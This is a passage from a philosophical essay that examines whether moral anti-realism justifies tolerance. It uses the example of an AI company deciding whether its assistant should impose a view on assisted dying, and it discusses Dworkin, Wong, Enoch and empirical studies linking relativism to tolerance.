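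This would help the tolerance argument, since denying moral truth would already imply that we should not interfere. But the fourth person's reasoning applies to genocide as much as to abortion. It would also make P1 a moral claim, which needs moral support. Dworkin suspected that people who call morality relative to culture often find that support in the conviction that universal claims are imperialistic and disrespectful. Someone who accepts relativism for this reason has already assumed that we should be tolerant, so they cannot claim to have derived tolerance from relativism.

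Dworkin's example also has a gap, because calling something a mistake is not the same as calling it morally wrong. An astronomer thinks it is a mistake to oppose a wedding because of the couple's star signs, but it doesn't follow that stopping the wedding would be immoral. Bloomfield finds a similar gap in what Dworkin says about slavery. In his reconstruction, Dworkin moves from "There is no right answer to whether slavery is wicked" to "It is false that slavery is wicked", and then to "Slavery is not wicked". A philosopher who thinks that moral sentences are neither true nor false will reject the first step. Bloomfield adds that a moral claim normally remains a moral claim when a "not" is added or removed. But the opposite of Dworkin's starting point is that there *is* a right answer about slavery, and someone can say this without revealing what they think the answer is.

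McPherson objects to another step in Dworkin's argument, the inference that a theory with moral implications must itself be a moral theory. One utilitarian may think that maximising happiness is right because God approves of it, and another because a fully informed and impartial observer would. They agree about which acts are right but disagree about what rightness is, and this disagreement is metaethical even though both views have moral implications.

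However, Dworkin's explanation of the appeal of archimedean scepticism seems right. Many people think it is arrogant to tell everyone who disagrees with them that they are in error, but they can't believe that genocide is unobjectionable. If scepticism changes only the *status* of moral convictions, they can stay modest and go on condemning genocide. The tolerance argument needs more, because P1 has to leave that condemnation alone and still count against imposing a view about assisted dying. A neutral theory would leave the condemnation alone but couldn't count against imposing the view, while a theory with the implications Dworkin alleged could count against imposing the view but would also undermine the condemnation.

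### Fantl's conjunction

Scorzo names Jeremy Fantl as one of the few philosophers to have questioned the neutrality of metaethics. In 2006 Fantl argued that no metaethical position is neutral, because each commits its holders to denying some moral statement. His example is the position that there are no moral properties, and the statement it rules out is a conjunction of two claims:

- Violent interference is right when someone is wrongly causing massive suffering.
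- Violent interference is wrong when only non-moral properties are at stake.

A person could easily believe both. They might think that only something of moral significance can justify violence, and that a torturer's wrongdoing is significant enough. Now suppose they become convinced that there are no moral properties. They still judge that the torturer is acting wrongly, and the victim is still in agony. But agony, fear and injury are non-moral properties, and on the new view there are no others in the situation. The first claim then says that it is right to stop the torturer by force, and the second says that it is wrong. So they have to deny the conjunction. (Error theorists get there faster by rejecting the second claim, since it calls something wrong.)

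The conjunction is a moral statement, so its denial appears to be one too, and the view that there are no moral properties isn't neutral. This assumes that the negation of a moral statement is always a moral statement. According to Bloomfield, Dreier considered this assumption safe, although he noted that one logical classification of sentences doesn't support it.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish tolerance, because it doesn't determine which of the two claims to give up. Someone who gives up the second can still use force to stop torturers, on the ground that agony matters whether or not it has a moral property. Only someone who keeps the second must oppose all violent interference, including interference with torturers, and that conclusion depends on the second claim, which is a moral premise much like P4. Opposing all violent interference is also the indiscriminate tolerance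 that Stace said nobody wants.

Implications of this kind are easy to produce, as Prior's examples help to show. Anyone who knows that the English commonly drink tea must also deny that the following are both true: (a) if the English commonly drink tea, all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and (b) it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If having such an implication is enough to make a statement morally loaded, then no statement is neutral, and we learn little about P1 in particular from its lack of neutrality.

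### Väyrynen's recipe

Väyrynen (2018), in *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory*, looks for implications with more substance. He thinks that some theories about the nature of morality have them, and offers a general recipe for finding them. Put in terms of morality, it goes like this:

- Some metaethical claims pick out a factor that makes a difference to what is right or wrong.
- A factor makes such a difference only if it is morally relevant.
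- To say that a factor is morally relevant is to make a moral claim, because it partly answers the question of what to do.
- So some metaethical claims commit their holders to moral claims.

One of Väyrynen's cases is about vagueness. The way English speakers use "morally permissible" may not settle whether it covers an abortion at 24 weeks. Suppose that two properties, A and B, fit our usage equally well, and that such an abortion has A but not B. Some philosophers think that when usage leaves a tie, a word refers to whichever property is, for example, metaphysically more fundamental. On this theory, the abortion is permissible if A is more fundamental and impermissible if B is. A metaphysical fact therefore affects what people may do. Väyrynen concludes that anyone who holds the theory must regard this fact as relevant to what to do, because otherwise the verdict would be arbitrary and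 we would have no reason to care whether our actions have A.

An obvious objection is that a theory of the word "permissible" isn't about permissibility, just as a theory of the word "tiger" isn't about tigers. Väyrynen replies that moral words are special, because accepting that something is right settles what to do. He admits he can't fully defend this reply, and the case is only as strong as the reply. But his recipe doesn't depend on the case, and it raises a useful question about the tolerance argument.

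Väyrynen suggests testing whether a factor makes a difference by removing it and seeing whether anything changes morally. Removing P1 means supposing that one moral outlook is correct and that the AI company knows which one. May the company then impose it on users who reject it? Someone who answers no, perhaps because people are entitled to make up their own minds, doesn't think P1 makes a difference and could leave it out of the argument. Anyone who thinks P1 does make a difference must hold that a company that knew the moral truth would be entitled to impose it. That is a moral commitment of the kind Väyrynen describes, and I doubt that many defenders of tolerance would accept it.

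None of this requires giving up the autonomy of morality, which McPherson defines as the thesis that non-moral claims are irrelevant to justifying a theory of right and wrong. He applies the thesis only to fundamental principles. The principle that it is wrong to fire loaded guns at innocent people is derivative, and its justification depends partly on facts about what guns do. P4 could also be derivative. Suppose a developer's fundamental principle is that nobody may override other people's judgement without some credential that those people lack. P1 would then help justify P4, as facts about guns help justify the principle about firing them, because P1 implies that independent truth can never be such a credential. The developer would still need a moral defence of the fundamental principle.

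Metaethics may also affect moral conclusions more slowly, through the methods people use to reach them. McPherson (2012), in *Unifying Moral Methodology*, argues that plausible metaethical accounts can help resolve disputes about method in ethics. For example, a theory of what moral intuitions are might change how much weight they deserve as evidence. This could eventually strengthen or weaken the case for tolerance, but P1 doesn't indicate which.

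### P4 under each anti-realist theory

For an error theorist, "Imposing an outlook is wrong" is untrue, because nothing is wrong. But Schroeder (2015) shows in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* that, on the usual understanding of the words, it is incoherent to say that all moral claims are false. An act is permissible exactly when refraining from it is not obligatory. So if "Imposing an outlook is permissible" were false, refraining would be obligatory, and there would be a moral truth. The simplest way to avoid this is to say that nothing is obligatory, which makes it permissible for users to live as they like and for the company to impose any outlook on them.

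Schroeder describes other versions of error theory that avoid this result. In one, all talk of permission and obligation presupposes something false, such as that God prefers a particular code of conduct. "Imposing is wrong" and "Imposing is permissible" then both fail, just as every answer to "When did you stop beating your wife?" fails if you never beat her. In another, "permissible" means something like "aptly permitted", and nothing is apt. P4 is untrue in all these versions. An error theorist can still dislike imposition and campaign against it, but can't consistently say it is wrong.

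Expressivism doesn't settle whether to accept P4. Expressivists explain what people do with the word "wrong", such as condemn things, and Schroeder points out that nothing about what is actually wrong follows from this. A developer who accepts P4 is expressing disapproval of imposition, and a missionary who rejects P4 doesn't share that disapproval, but they can disagree in this way without either of them misunderstanding expressivism.

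On hybrid theories, however, "wrong" both condemns an action and attributes some feature to it. Schroeder argues that these theories do have moral implications, because a theorist who specifies the feature and keeps using the word must accept that actions with that feature are wrong. Any support for tolerance comes from the choice of feature. If the feature is overriding people's choices, the theory supports tolerance, but if it is reducing happiness, the theory supports tolerance only when tolerance makes people happier.

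Blackburn's quasi-realism fits P1 poorly because he agrees with Dworkin that calling genocide "objectively" wrong is itself a moral remark, and an expressivist who abhors genocide can make it. Dworkin (1997) replied that Blackburn's position is self-defeating and denied that he and Blackburn had much in common.

Relativism makes P4 true for some people and false for others. Schroeder observes that the bare claim that moral truth is relative has no moral implications, but that a complete relativist theory does for anyone who knows their own perspective. Suppose the theory is that "Imposing is wrong" is true relative to a perspective if and only if the standards of that perspective forbid imposing. From this theory, a developer whose standards forbid imposing can conclude that it is wrong, and a developer whose standards encourage it can conclude that it isn't. P4 is then part of only some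 moral outlooks, and by P2 those outlooks have no better claim than their rivals to a place in an AI system.

Constructivists would say that P4 is correct if the right procedure yields it, so their answer depends on the procedure.

### Losing a reason

Suppose the executives of an AI company planned to have their assistant tell users that assisted dying is wrong, only because they think it is objectively wrong. If they come to accept P1, they lose that reason. They may find others, such as their own disgust at the practice or their largest customers' opposition to it. But if they find none, they have no reason to go ahead, which is different from having a reason not to. Most people have no reason to count the bricks in a wall, for example, but it wouldn't be wrong for them to do so.

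Losing a reason can still change what someone does. If the executives disliked overriding their users' judgement, and were prepared to do it only because they thought the truth required it, accepting P1 would move them towards tolerance. But P1 could have this effect only if they already had that dislike, or a moral principle against overriding users' judgement. David Enoch's argument from impartiality also relies on a moral principle, about how to treat people whose preferences conflict.

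P1 also rules out some of the other side's reasons. A user might protest that the assistant's preaching violates her autonomy, and that autonomy is valuable whatever the company thinks. If P1 is true, she can't appeal to a value that holds independently of what people care about, any more than the executives can. She can only argue from something the executives already care about.

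## Adding a moral premise: justification to others and impartiality

If anti-realism only removes reasons, a defender of tolerance needs a moral premise that makes their absence matter. P4 is such a premise, but it relies on the ambiguous phrase "better claim". David Wong, a relativist, proposed a more precise premise to argue from relativism to tolerance. David Enoch, a realist, proposed another in an argument against anti-realism, but an anti-realist can use it to argue for tolerance instead.

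### Wong's justification principle

In *Moral Relativity* (1984), Wong proposed that, roughly, we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this "justification principle" is already a principle of tolerance of sorts. For example, it rules out interfering with people because of a factual mistake, whatever the nature of morality. Wong thought that it rules out more if relativism is true.

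The encyclopedia's example is a society that restricts the press for the good of the community. A neighbouring country believes in an individual right to free speech and is considering sanctions to make the society lift its restrictions. If free speech is part of the one true morality, and rational, informed people can recognise this, the neighbours could justify the sanctions to the society's members. But suppose relativism is true, and the right to free speech holds only in the neighbouring country. The neighbours can still correct factual errors, perhaps by showing that censorship has hidden an epidemic, and point out contradictions in the censors' reasoning. After that, they can appeal only to the value of free speech, which has no authority for the people they are addressing. They cannot justify the sanctions to the society's members, so they should not impose them.

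The same reasoning applies to an AI company that disapproves of assisted dying:

- The company should not interfere with users unless it could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.
- Withholding information from a user who wants to arrange an assisted death interferes with that user.
- The company's only reason is a moral outlook that the user rejects, and no fact or logical argument would give the user a reason to accept it.
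- So the company should not withhold the information.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is much narrower than C. If Cohen is right that stating a view isn't interference, the assistant may tell every user that assisted dying is wrong, so long as it also answers their questions. The company doesn't have to be neutral, and it doesn't have to consult anyone about the assistant's values. (John Rawls's grounds for state neutrality and contractualist approaches to AI also appeal to what people could justify to one another, but they ask for more than non-interference.)

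### What the principle costs

Wong derived the justification principle from Immanuel Kant, who rejected relativism, so a relativist can't simply adopt Kant's reasons for it. Wong thought there might be other reasons to accept the principle. This is possible, since people often keep a principle after giving up the theory that led them to it. But for a relativist the principle then has the same limit as P4, because it gives a country a reason to leave its neighbour's press alone only if that country already accepts the principle.

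The principle also has awkward results when the people being interfered with are interfering with others. The censors in the restrictive society may be imprisoning journalists who care deeply about free speech, and they can't justify this to the journalists. But outsiders who want to free the journalists can't justify the rescue to the censors either. Unless Wong's principle has exceptions, it rules out both the imprisonment and the attempt to end it.

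The most serious objection is Ressler's objection to Bennigson, that with the principle in place, disagreement alone may support tolerance without relativism. Whether this is right depends on whom we have to justify interference to. If we had to justify it to people as they actually are, disagreement would be enough, because the censors reject free speech and that would settle the matter under any theory of what morality is.

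But Wong's principle refers to rational, well-informed people, so it forbids interference only where the disagreement would survive better information and clearer thinking. Relativism contributes to the argument by explaining why some disagreements would survive.

But a realist can also expect these disagreements to survive. Someone might believe that God forbids assisted dying, that this makes it objectively wrong, and that people can know this only through revelation. This person could admit that a rational, well-informed atheist might never be convinced. Conversely, a constructivist might accept P1 and still think that all rational, informed people would reach the same verdict. P1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for disagreement that reasoning can't resolve, which Wong's argument requires.

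### Wong's later case for accommodation

Wong later developed pluralistic relativism, the view that there is more than one true morality but not every morality is true. He thinks morality exists to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. Since people are fairly self-interested, for instance, any plausible morality will include some norm of returning good for good. Many moralities fall within these limits, and they often share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (Wong 2023) compares traditions that prioritize relationships and community with traditions that prioritize personal autonomy and rights.

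He offers this view as the best explanation of "moral ambivalence", in which we disagree with someone but see that they are being reasonable, and so become less confident that we are uniquely right. A doctor who opposes assisted dying may feel this way about a colleague who has cared for the same patients and reached the opposite conclusion.

Wong now argues that any adequate morality will include a value he calls accommodation. *Coping with Moral Difference* (2006), the last chapter of *Natural Moralities* (2006), recommends accepting that serious disagreement is inescapable and trying to maintain a constructive relationship with opponents. This requires more than tolerance, because one can tolerate people without ever speaking to them. It includes being open to compromise, working with opponents on other issues, and concentrating on the parts of one's own moral projects most likely to win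 agreement. For example, supporters and opponents of assisted dying could campaign together for better palliative care without either side changing its mind.

This argument avoids the objection that tolerance binds only the societies that already value it, because accommodation is supposed to be part of every adequate morality. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument relies on the universal part of Wong's view. Its premises are that serious moral disagreement is inevitable and that one function of morality is to promote cooperation. Neither premise implies that there is more than one true morality, so a realist could accept both and conclude that the one true morality requires accommodation. Although a relativist makes this argument for something like tolerance, it does not depend on relativism.

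Wong's argument also has a gap, because a society can secure a good deal of cooperation by suppressing its dissenters, as many have. To get from cooperation to peaceful, non-coercive relations with opponents, Wong needs the further claim that coerced cooperation is not good enough. Relativism doesn't support that claim, though individual flourishing, which he treats as morality's other function, may.

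### Enoch's argument from impartiality

Enoch starts with people who have to act together but want different things. In an interview with Marshall, *shameless realism goes robust*, he imagines two friends who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla. Enoch thinks each should be willing to compromise, perhaps on strawberry if it is their shared second choice. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he calls the underlying principle Impartiality. When people's mere preferences conflict, they should look for a solution that gives each side equal weight, and "standing one's ground" is morally wrong.

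Factual disputes are different. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, illustrate this with two people trying to defuse a bomb. One correctly believes they should cut the red wire, and the other wants to cut the blue wire, which would set off the bomb. The first person shouldn't agree to toss a coin. Enoch thinks moral disputes often resemble this one. If two researchers have to choose between a method that causes animals serious suffering and a slightly more expensive one that doesn't, the researcher who objects to the suffering is entitled to insist on the second.

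He uses this contrast against theories on which moral judgements express or depend on our preferences and attitudes:

- If such a theory is true, moral conflicts are conflicts of preference.
- In conflicts of preference, people should compromise and not stand their ground.
- So if such a theory is true, people should compromise in moral conflicts.
- But in some moral conflicts, such as the one about the animals, it is permissible to stand one's ground.
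- So no such theory is true.

In *Impartiality and Realism* (2018), a reply to a critic, Enoch describes this as an argument from the first-order implications of denying that morality is objective, with impartiality as the bridge premise. Faraci (2012), reviewing *Taking Morality Seriously*, notes that an error theorist can't accept a substantive moral premise like impartiality, so the argument has no force against error theory.

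Enoch grants that Impartiality doesn't hold for all conflicts of preference, and may even be the exception rather than the rule. He thinks people in factual disputes may stand their ground when they are right and better justified than their opponents, but should often move towards the view of someone who is just as well justified.

### Running the argument the other way

Someone might be more confident that morality is a matter of preference than that people may stand their ground in a moral conflict. They can then keep the first two steps, reject the fourth, and conclude that we should compromise in moral conflicts, including those over assisted dying. In the interview, Enoch recognises that some people would put morality on the ice-cream side of his distinction.

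The reversed argument is a version of the tolerance argument with Impartiality in place of P4. It supports fair procedures, which are a different part of C from the one Wong's argument supports. But a fair procedure can lead to interference. Suppose the company's users are evenly divided and must all share one assistant. The company could settle the matter impartially by tossing a coin and still end up with an intolerant result, an assistant that refuses to discuss assisted dying with anybody.

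The reversal also has consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who makes it has to offer the same compromise to the researcher who doesn't care about the animals, or to somebody who finds a stray dog and wants to torture it. And if all moral judgements are preferences, Impartiality is one too, so a person who insists on tossing the coin when someone else refuses is standing their ground on that preference.

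Enoch's critics have mostly defended anti-realism in a different way, by arguing that anti-realists may also stand their ground. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, question whether conflicts of preference generally call for compromise. If you own two watches and want to keep both, and I have none and want both of yours, you don't owe me one. Enoch suggested to them that Impartiality might apply only where people need to coordinate, or that the pressure to compromise is always there but other considerations often outweigh it. They reply to the first suggestion that the need to coordinate may explain why we should compromise in those cases. The second suggestion seems implausible to them, because a Syracuse lacrosse fan is under no pressure at all to be impartial between Syracuse and Cornell.

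Manne and Sobel think that whether people should compromise depends on how important it is that one side gets its way. They test this with pairs of cases that are alike except that one conflict is moral and the other isn't. In the first pair, Jack wants to add shrimp to the vegetarian meals he shares with his wife, Jill. In one version she finds shrimp disgusting, and in the other she likes the taste but thinks eating shrimp is wrong. Manne and Sobel think that Jill may refuse in both versions, because it is important to have a veto over what one eats. In another pair, two friends disagree about how to spend an afternoon together. In one version they are choosing between a film and tennis for fun, and in the other they are choosing between two kinds of volunteering on moral grounds. Manne and Sobel think the friends should compromise in both.

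Enoch said of an earlier version of Manne and Sobel's argument that he was entitled to hold importance fixed and see whether any difference remained. He later answered them in print in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014). Manne and Sobel try to hold importance fixed in their pairs of cases, and they find no difference. Some readers may find one, since asking Jill to do something she believes is wrong seems worse than asking her to eat something she dislikes. But the cases show that a conflict of preference can permit someone to stand their ground.

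Expressivists have an explanation too. Sinclair (2014) argues in *On Standing One's Ground* that moral attitudes can be "serious negotiating concerns", which differ psychologically from a taste for tennis. People endorse these concerns on reflection, resist losing them, regard them as very important and hope others will come to share them. He imagines two nations that claim the same river island, which is central to the national identity of each. No moral truth settles who has the better claim, but he thinks both may refuse to decide by tossing a coin. Björnsson and Francén Olinder add that a judgement about what is right already takes everybody's preferences into account, so we have no reason to count it as one more preference.

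Sepielli, reviewing *Taking Morality Seriously*, keeps Impartiality but counts the dog as a party to the conflict. The dog's interest in not being tortured is far stronger than anyone's interest in torturing it, so the impartial solution is to insist on protecting the dog. He also suggests that offensive tastes deserve little or no weight. On this approach, an impartial decision about assisted dying would have to look beyond the views of the two sides and give great weight to the interests of patients who want to die and of patients whom legalisation might put under pressure.

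If these replies succeed, they help anti-realists but undermine the reversed argument, because anti-realism then doesn't commit anyone to compromise on a question as important as assisted dying. If they fail, the reversed argument succeeds, but the same reasoning also requires a coin toss to settle the dispute over the dog. A defender could limit Impartiality to disputes in which both positions are reasonable, which would exclude the torturer. But then they would have to say which positions are reasonable, and they can't work that out from P1.

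### Removing one premise at a time

To see how much anti-realism contributes, suppose the company plans to have its assistant refuse to explain how to arrange an assisted death where it is legal. We can ask whether the refusal is still wrong if we drop anti-realism and keep the bridge premise, and then ask again with anti-realism restored and the bridge premise dropped. In Väyrynen's version of this test, the company knows the moral truth, but here we only need to stop assuming that there isn't one.

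If we drop anti-realism but keep Wong's principle, the refusal may well still be wrong. The company can no longer argue from metaethics that nothing would convince its users. But it can observe that thoughtful, well-informed people on both sides have heard each other's arguments for decades. If their disagreement would survive any further information, the company can't justify the refusal to users who reject its outlook, whether or not one side is objectively right. If we drop Wong's principle instead, the company knows that it can't justify the refusal to those users, but it has no reason to care.

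Anti-realism matters more when Impartiality is the added moral premise. If moral realism is true, the dispute might resemble the one about the bomb, and a company that was right and better justified than its users could refuse to compromise. But executives at an AI company are unlikely to understand assisted dying better than the doctors, patients and clergy who use their product. On Enoch's account of factual disputes, they should often compromise anyway because they are uncertain. If we accept anti-realism but drop Impartiality, the company and its users simply want different things, and the company can get what it wants because it controls the assistant.

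A third bridge premise is that nobody should obstruct a competent adult's lawful decision about their own death merely because they disapprove of it. On this premise, the company's refusal is wrong whether or not anti-realism is true, so the argument doesn't need anti-realism. But some opponents of assisted dying reject the premise, and a developer who relies on it has taken a side against them.

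## Whether people who reject objective morality are more tolerant

Believing in moral anti-realism might make people more tolerant even if it gives them no reason to be. Westermarck predicted an effect of this kind, and psychologists can test for it whether or not anti-realism justifies tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a psychological link would not show a logical one, although people who already think that relativism justifies tolerance might draw some support from it.

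A correlation between anti-realism and tolerance would not show that anti-realism makes people more tolerant, because tolerant people may find anti-realism attractive. A direct test would change people's views about metaethics and then observe how they treat someone who disagrees with them. However, most of the research is correlational, and the best-known experiments measured generosity and honesty instead of tolerance.

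### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure belief in objective morality with methods that Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley used in 2008. In one task, participants read a moral statement, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, and classified it as true, false, or an opinion or attitude. In another, they learned that someone disagreed with them about such a statement, then said whether one of the two had to be mistaken. Those who said yes counted as objectivists, roughly what philosophers call realists. Psychologists using questions like these have found that most people are objectivists about some issues and not others. For instance, people give more objectivist answers about robbery than about abortion.

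But participants may not be answering the question the researchers meant to ask. One of Goodwin and Darley's statements was about firing a gun into a crowd, and a participant suggested that the person who disagreed might be thinking of cases where others needed protection from a threat. Someone who reads the disagreement this way can say that neither side is mistaken without being any kind of relativist, because the two people are talking about different situations. Goodwin and Darley asked participants to explain the disagreement and excluded 7 of 102 responses for misreadings like this. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, recoded 100 of those responses and found that only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. Another 44% gave some other explanation, and 15% were unclear.

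The answer options are also flawed. Pölzler (2018) points out in *How to Measure Moral Realism* that an expressivist has no good answer to a question that offers only "both can be correct" and "one must be mistaken". If the two people who disagree belong to the same culture, a cultural relativist should say that one of them is mistaken, because their culture has only one prevailing standard, and the researchers would then count this relativist as a realist. In the task with three options, "true" and "false" are not distinctively realist answers, because error theorists think that moral statements are false and relativists think that some are true.

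Random errors would mostly hide a real link between anti-realism and tolerance, but these errors may not be random. A participant who charitably assumes that the other person was thinking of self-defence will count as a relativist, and is probably also more tolerant of people who disagree. Charity could then produce a correlation between "relativism" and tolerance even in people who have no views about metaethics.

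Replicating a study's result does not show that the result was interpreted correctly. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues reported in 2011 that people gave more relativist answers when one party to a moral disagreement came from a remote warrior tribe, or from an alien species that cared only about making pentagons. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication. But Moss, Montealegre and colleagues write in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025) that later work has convincingly challenged the interpretation of these answers. Participants seem to have assumed that the strangers did not fully understand the acts they were judging.

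### Objectivity or conviction?

Much of the evidence that objectivists are less tolerant comes from the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright and her co-authors. Her 2008 paper with Cullum and Schwab, *The Cognitive and Affective Dimensions of Moral Conviction*, measured tolerance through behaviour as well as attitudes, which is rare in this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it and her 2014 study with McWhite and Grandjean as evidence that people who regard a moral issue as objective tend to be less tolerant about it. Goodwin and Darley (2012) similarly found that the more objective people thought an issue was, the less comfortable they were with someone who disagreed about it, even after allowing for how strongly they held their own view.

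These are correlations, and the 2008 study was about moral conviction, not belief in objective morality. The two are hard to separate in practice. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports that people experience their moral convictions as universally and objectively true.

Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, tried to separate them using a better measure of realism. They were testing an argument by "moral abolitionists", philosophers who want people to stop making moral judgements, partly because they think such judgements lead to intolerance. In the first of three studies, 159 online participants considered fifteen statements, twelve about behaviour and three about plain facts. They classified each as a personal choice, a social convention, a moral issue or a scientific fact. They then imagined two people from the same culture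 disagreeing about the statement, and could answer that one was right, both were right, both were wrong, or neither was right or wrong. Anyone who answered that one was right went on to consider a disagreement between cultures, and then one between worlds in which God wills different things. Only people who said at all three stages that one side was right and the other wrong counted as realists.

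Of the participants, 62% classified one of the behaviours, helping terminally ill patients to end their lives, as a moral issue, and 82% gave anti-realist answers about it. Of the six mainly moral issues, only selling children on the internet got mostly realist answers, at 62%. But the measure has problems, because 40% of participants also gave an anti-realist answer about the chemical formula of water. This may be partly due to the wording. One option was that neither person is right or wrong because their sentences don't try to state moral truths, and a sentence about water doesn't try to state one.

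Wright and Pölzler measured tolerance by asking participants whether they would accept a law against a behaviour, befriend someone who disagreed with them about it, or publicly shame someone who engaged in it. Participants were less tolerant about issues they considered moral than about those they considered personal or conventional. The difference came mainly from moral issues about which they were realists. When they were anti-realists about a moral issue, they were not significantly less tolerant about it than about social conventions.

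However, this compares different issues as well as different views of morality. A participant who was a realist about selling children and an anti-realist about assisted dying would be less tolerant of selling children because it is far worse. A fairer comparison would be between people who disapprove equally of the same practice but disagree about whether it is objectively wrong.

Wright and Pölzler built a statistical model of intolerance that included realism, conviction and how far participants thought their community agreed with them. Conviction predicted intolerance more strongly than realism did. Its standardised coefficient was 0.58, so a difference of one standard deviation in conviction went with a difference of 0.58 standard deviations in intolerance. Realism's direct coefficient was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. But realism predicted conviction, with a coefficient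 of 0.47, so its indirect link to intolerance through conviction was about 0.27 (0.47 times 0.58). If believing that an issue is objective makes people feel more strongly about it, and strong feeling makes them intolerant, anti-realism would promote tolerance by weakening that feeling. If strong feeling instead makes an issue seem objective, changing people's metaethics might not make them more tolerant. The model can't show which explanation is right because participants gave all their answers in one sitting.

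In the third study, humbler people were more tolerant, partly because they were less inclined towards realism and partly for other reasons. A realist could therefore become more tolerant by becoming humbler, without giving up realism.

*Folk moral objectivism and its measurement* (2019) uses a questionnaire that separates two parts of objectivism, the belief that moral truth is independent and the belief that it is universal. People who thought moral truth was universal were more punitive towards those who broke norms, while people who thought it was independent were less punitive. P1 denies independence, so on this measure the people who would reject P1 were less punitive, the opposite of what defenders of the tolerance argument would expect.

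Relativism and tolerance are also distinct traits. In *Relativism or tolerance?*, Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) developed a separate scale for each and gave both to nine samples totalling more than 3,200 people. The scores overlapped, but the two traits related differently to politics and moral values. Relativists tended to be politically liberal, to care less about moral values and to act on them less. Tolerance was only weakly related to liberal politics but strongly related to a broad range of moral values, both liberal and conservative. So tolerant people in these samples typically had strong moral commitments, as one would expect if tolerance involves putting up with things one disapproves of.

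### Tolerance as a cause of relativism

Several experiments indicate that social attitudes can influence people's metaethical views, so relativism may partly be a result of tolerance. Moss and colleagues describe 2020 work by Yilmaz and others in which making people more tolerant of other groups also made them less objectivist about morality. In other experiments, people gave less objectivist answers after cooperating with someone than after competing, and more objectivist answers when they wanted to punish.

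Moss and colleagues think that people express relativist or objectivist views partly to signal whether they will tolerate disagreement. In the first of their five preregistered studies, 210 Americans read how a man called John had answered a question about moral disagreement. About half read that John thought there could be at most one correct answer, and the others that he thought each side could be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character, and preferred him as a neighbour or friend. The second study confirmed this, but participants also considered objectivists more serious about morality.

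In another of the studies, participants changed their metaethical answers when asked to respond in the way that would most impress a person who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when simply told that such a person would evaluate them. So the experiments show that professing relativism makes people seem tolerant, but it is uncertain how often people profess it for that reason. If they sometimes do, then in questionnaires covering both metaethics and tolerance, both sets of answers may reflect the same wish to seem easy-going.

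### Giving and cheating

Critics of relativism have long feared that it makes people behave worse. The first experiment in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012) took place on the street near Boston subway stations, where Durwin was collecting donations for a children's charity. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 people whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever one comes from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that there are no absolute right answers to moral questions. He asked a control group of 47 neither question. People asked the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups.

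In their second experiment, Young and Durwin asked people online how much of $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice. Across the 191 responses analysed, the average was $9.86 after a realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist question and $6.17 after a question about online research.

In both experiments, the anti-realist group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the results are evidence that a reminder of realism increases giving, not that anti-realism reduces it. The questions did not change anyone's view, and nearly everyone agreed with whichever one they heard. The experiments therefore compared people who had been prompted with different ideas, not realists with anti-realists. The realist question was also about whether morality is the same everywhere, and many constructivists would accept that it is.

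There are other reasons for caution. Durwin knew the hypothesis and assigned the conditions in sequence rather than at random, although canvassers who did not know the hypothesis got the same basic pattern. The online donations were hypothetical, and about 80% of the realist group said they would give something, compared with about 90% of each of the other groups. That difference was not significant, but it does not match the doubling on the street. There seems to be no independent replication.

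More worryingly, Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013) that participants who had read an argument for relativism were more likely to cheat for a prize than those who had read an argument for absolutism. This is only partly consistent with the Boston results, where a reminder of anti-realism did not change behaviour.

Both pairs of experiments tested whether a brief reading or question can change moral conduct, and related findings have not replicated well. Young and Durwin cited a 2008 study in which people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments, and suggested that such reminders might work by making people think of morality as real. Nineteen laboratories later tested 4,674 people and could not reproduce that effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect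 of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. This does not refute Young and Durwin or Rai and Holyoak, who used different materials, but their results need similarly large replications before anyone relies on them.

If thinking of morality as real does make people act on their values, it could make them less tolerant as well as more generous. The same motivation that leads one person to give to charity could lead an opponent of assisted dying to obstruct a patient. Young and Durwin chose a children's charity because nearly everyone approves of helping poor children, and they warned that the effect might differ for a controversial cause.

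### Prinz's claim

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a relativist, accepts that relativism provides no reason for tolerance. But in 2007 he claimed that believing in relativism makes people more tolerant, and that this is an advantage of the view. The correlational studies give some support to the claim that it makes people more tolerant, though they don't establish that relativism is the cause.

The second part assumes that tolerance is good. Someone who thinks that heresy endangers souls would count the same finding against relativism. Prinz can reply that he and most of his readers value tolerance. That is a good reply to those readers, but it makes the advantage depend on a moral premise that relativism doesn't supply. Even people who value tolerance don't want more of it everywhere. Wright and Pölzler mention David Brink's objection that intolerance is not always bad, and their own list of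 behaviours illustrates it, since few people would want a theory to make them more tolerant of selling children. If the effects of believing relativism count in its favour, any effects on cheating and charity must count as well. None of these effects is evidence that relativism is true.

The advantage Prinz claims for relativism may also be smallest on questions where people want more tolerance. Four in five participants in Wright and Pölzler's study already gave anti-realist answers about assisted dying, so converting people to relativism would barely change how most of them think about it.

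## From scepticism about values to democracy and the neutral state

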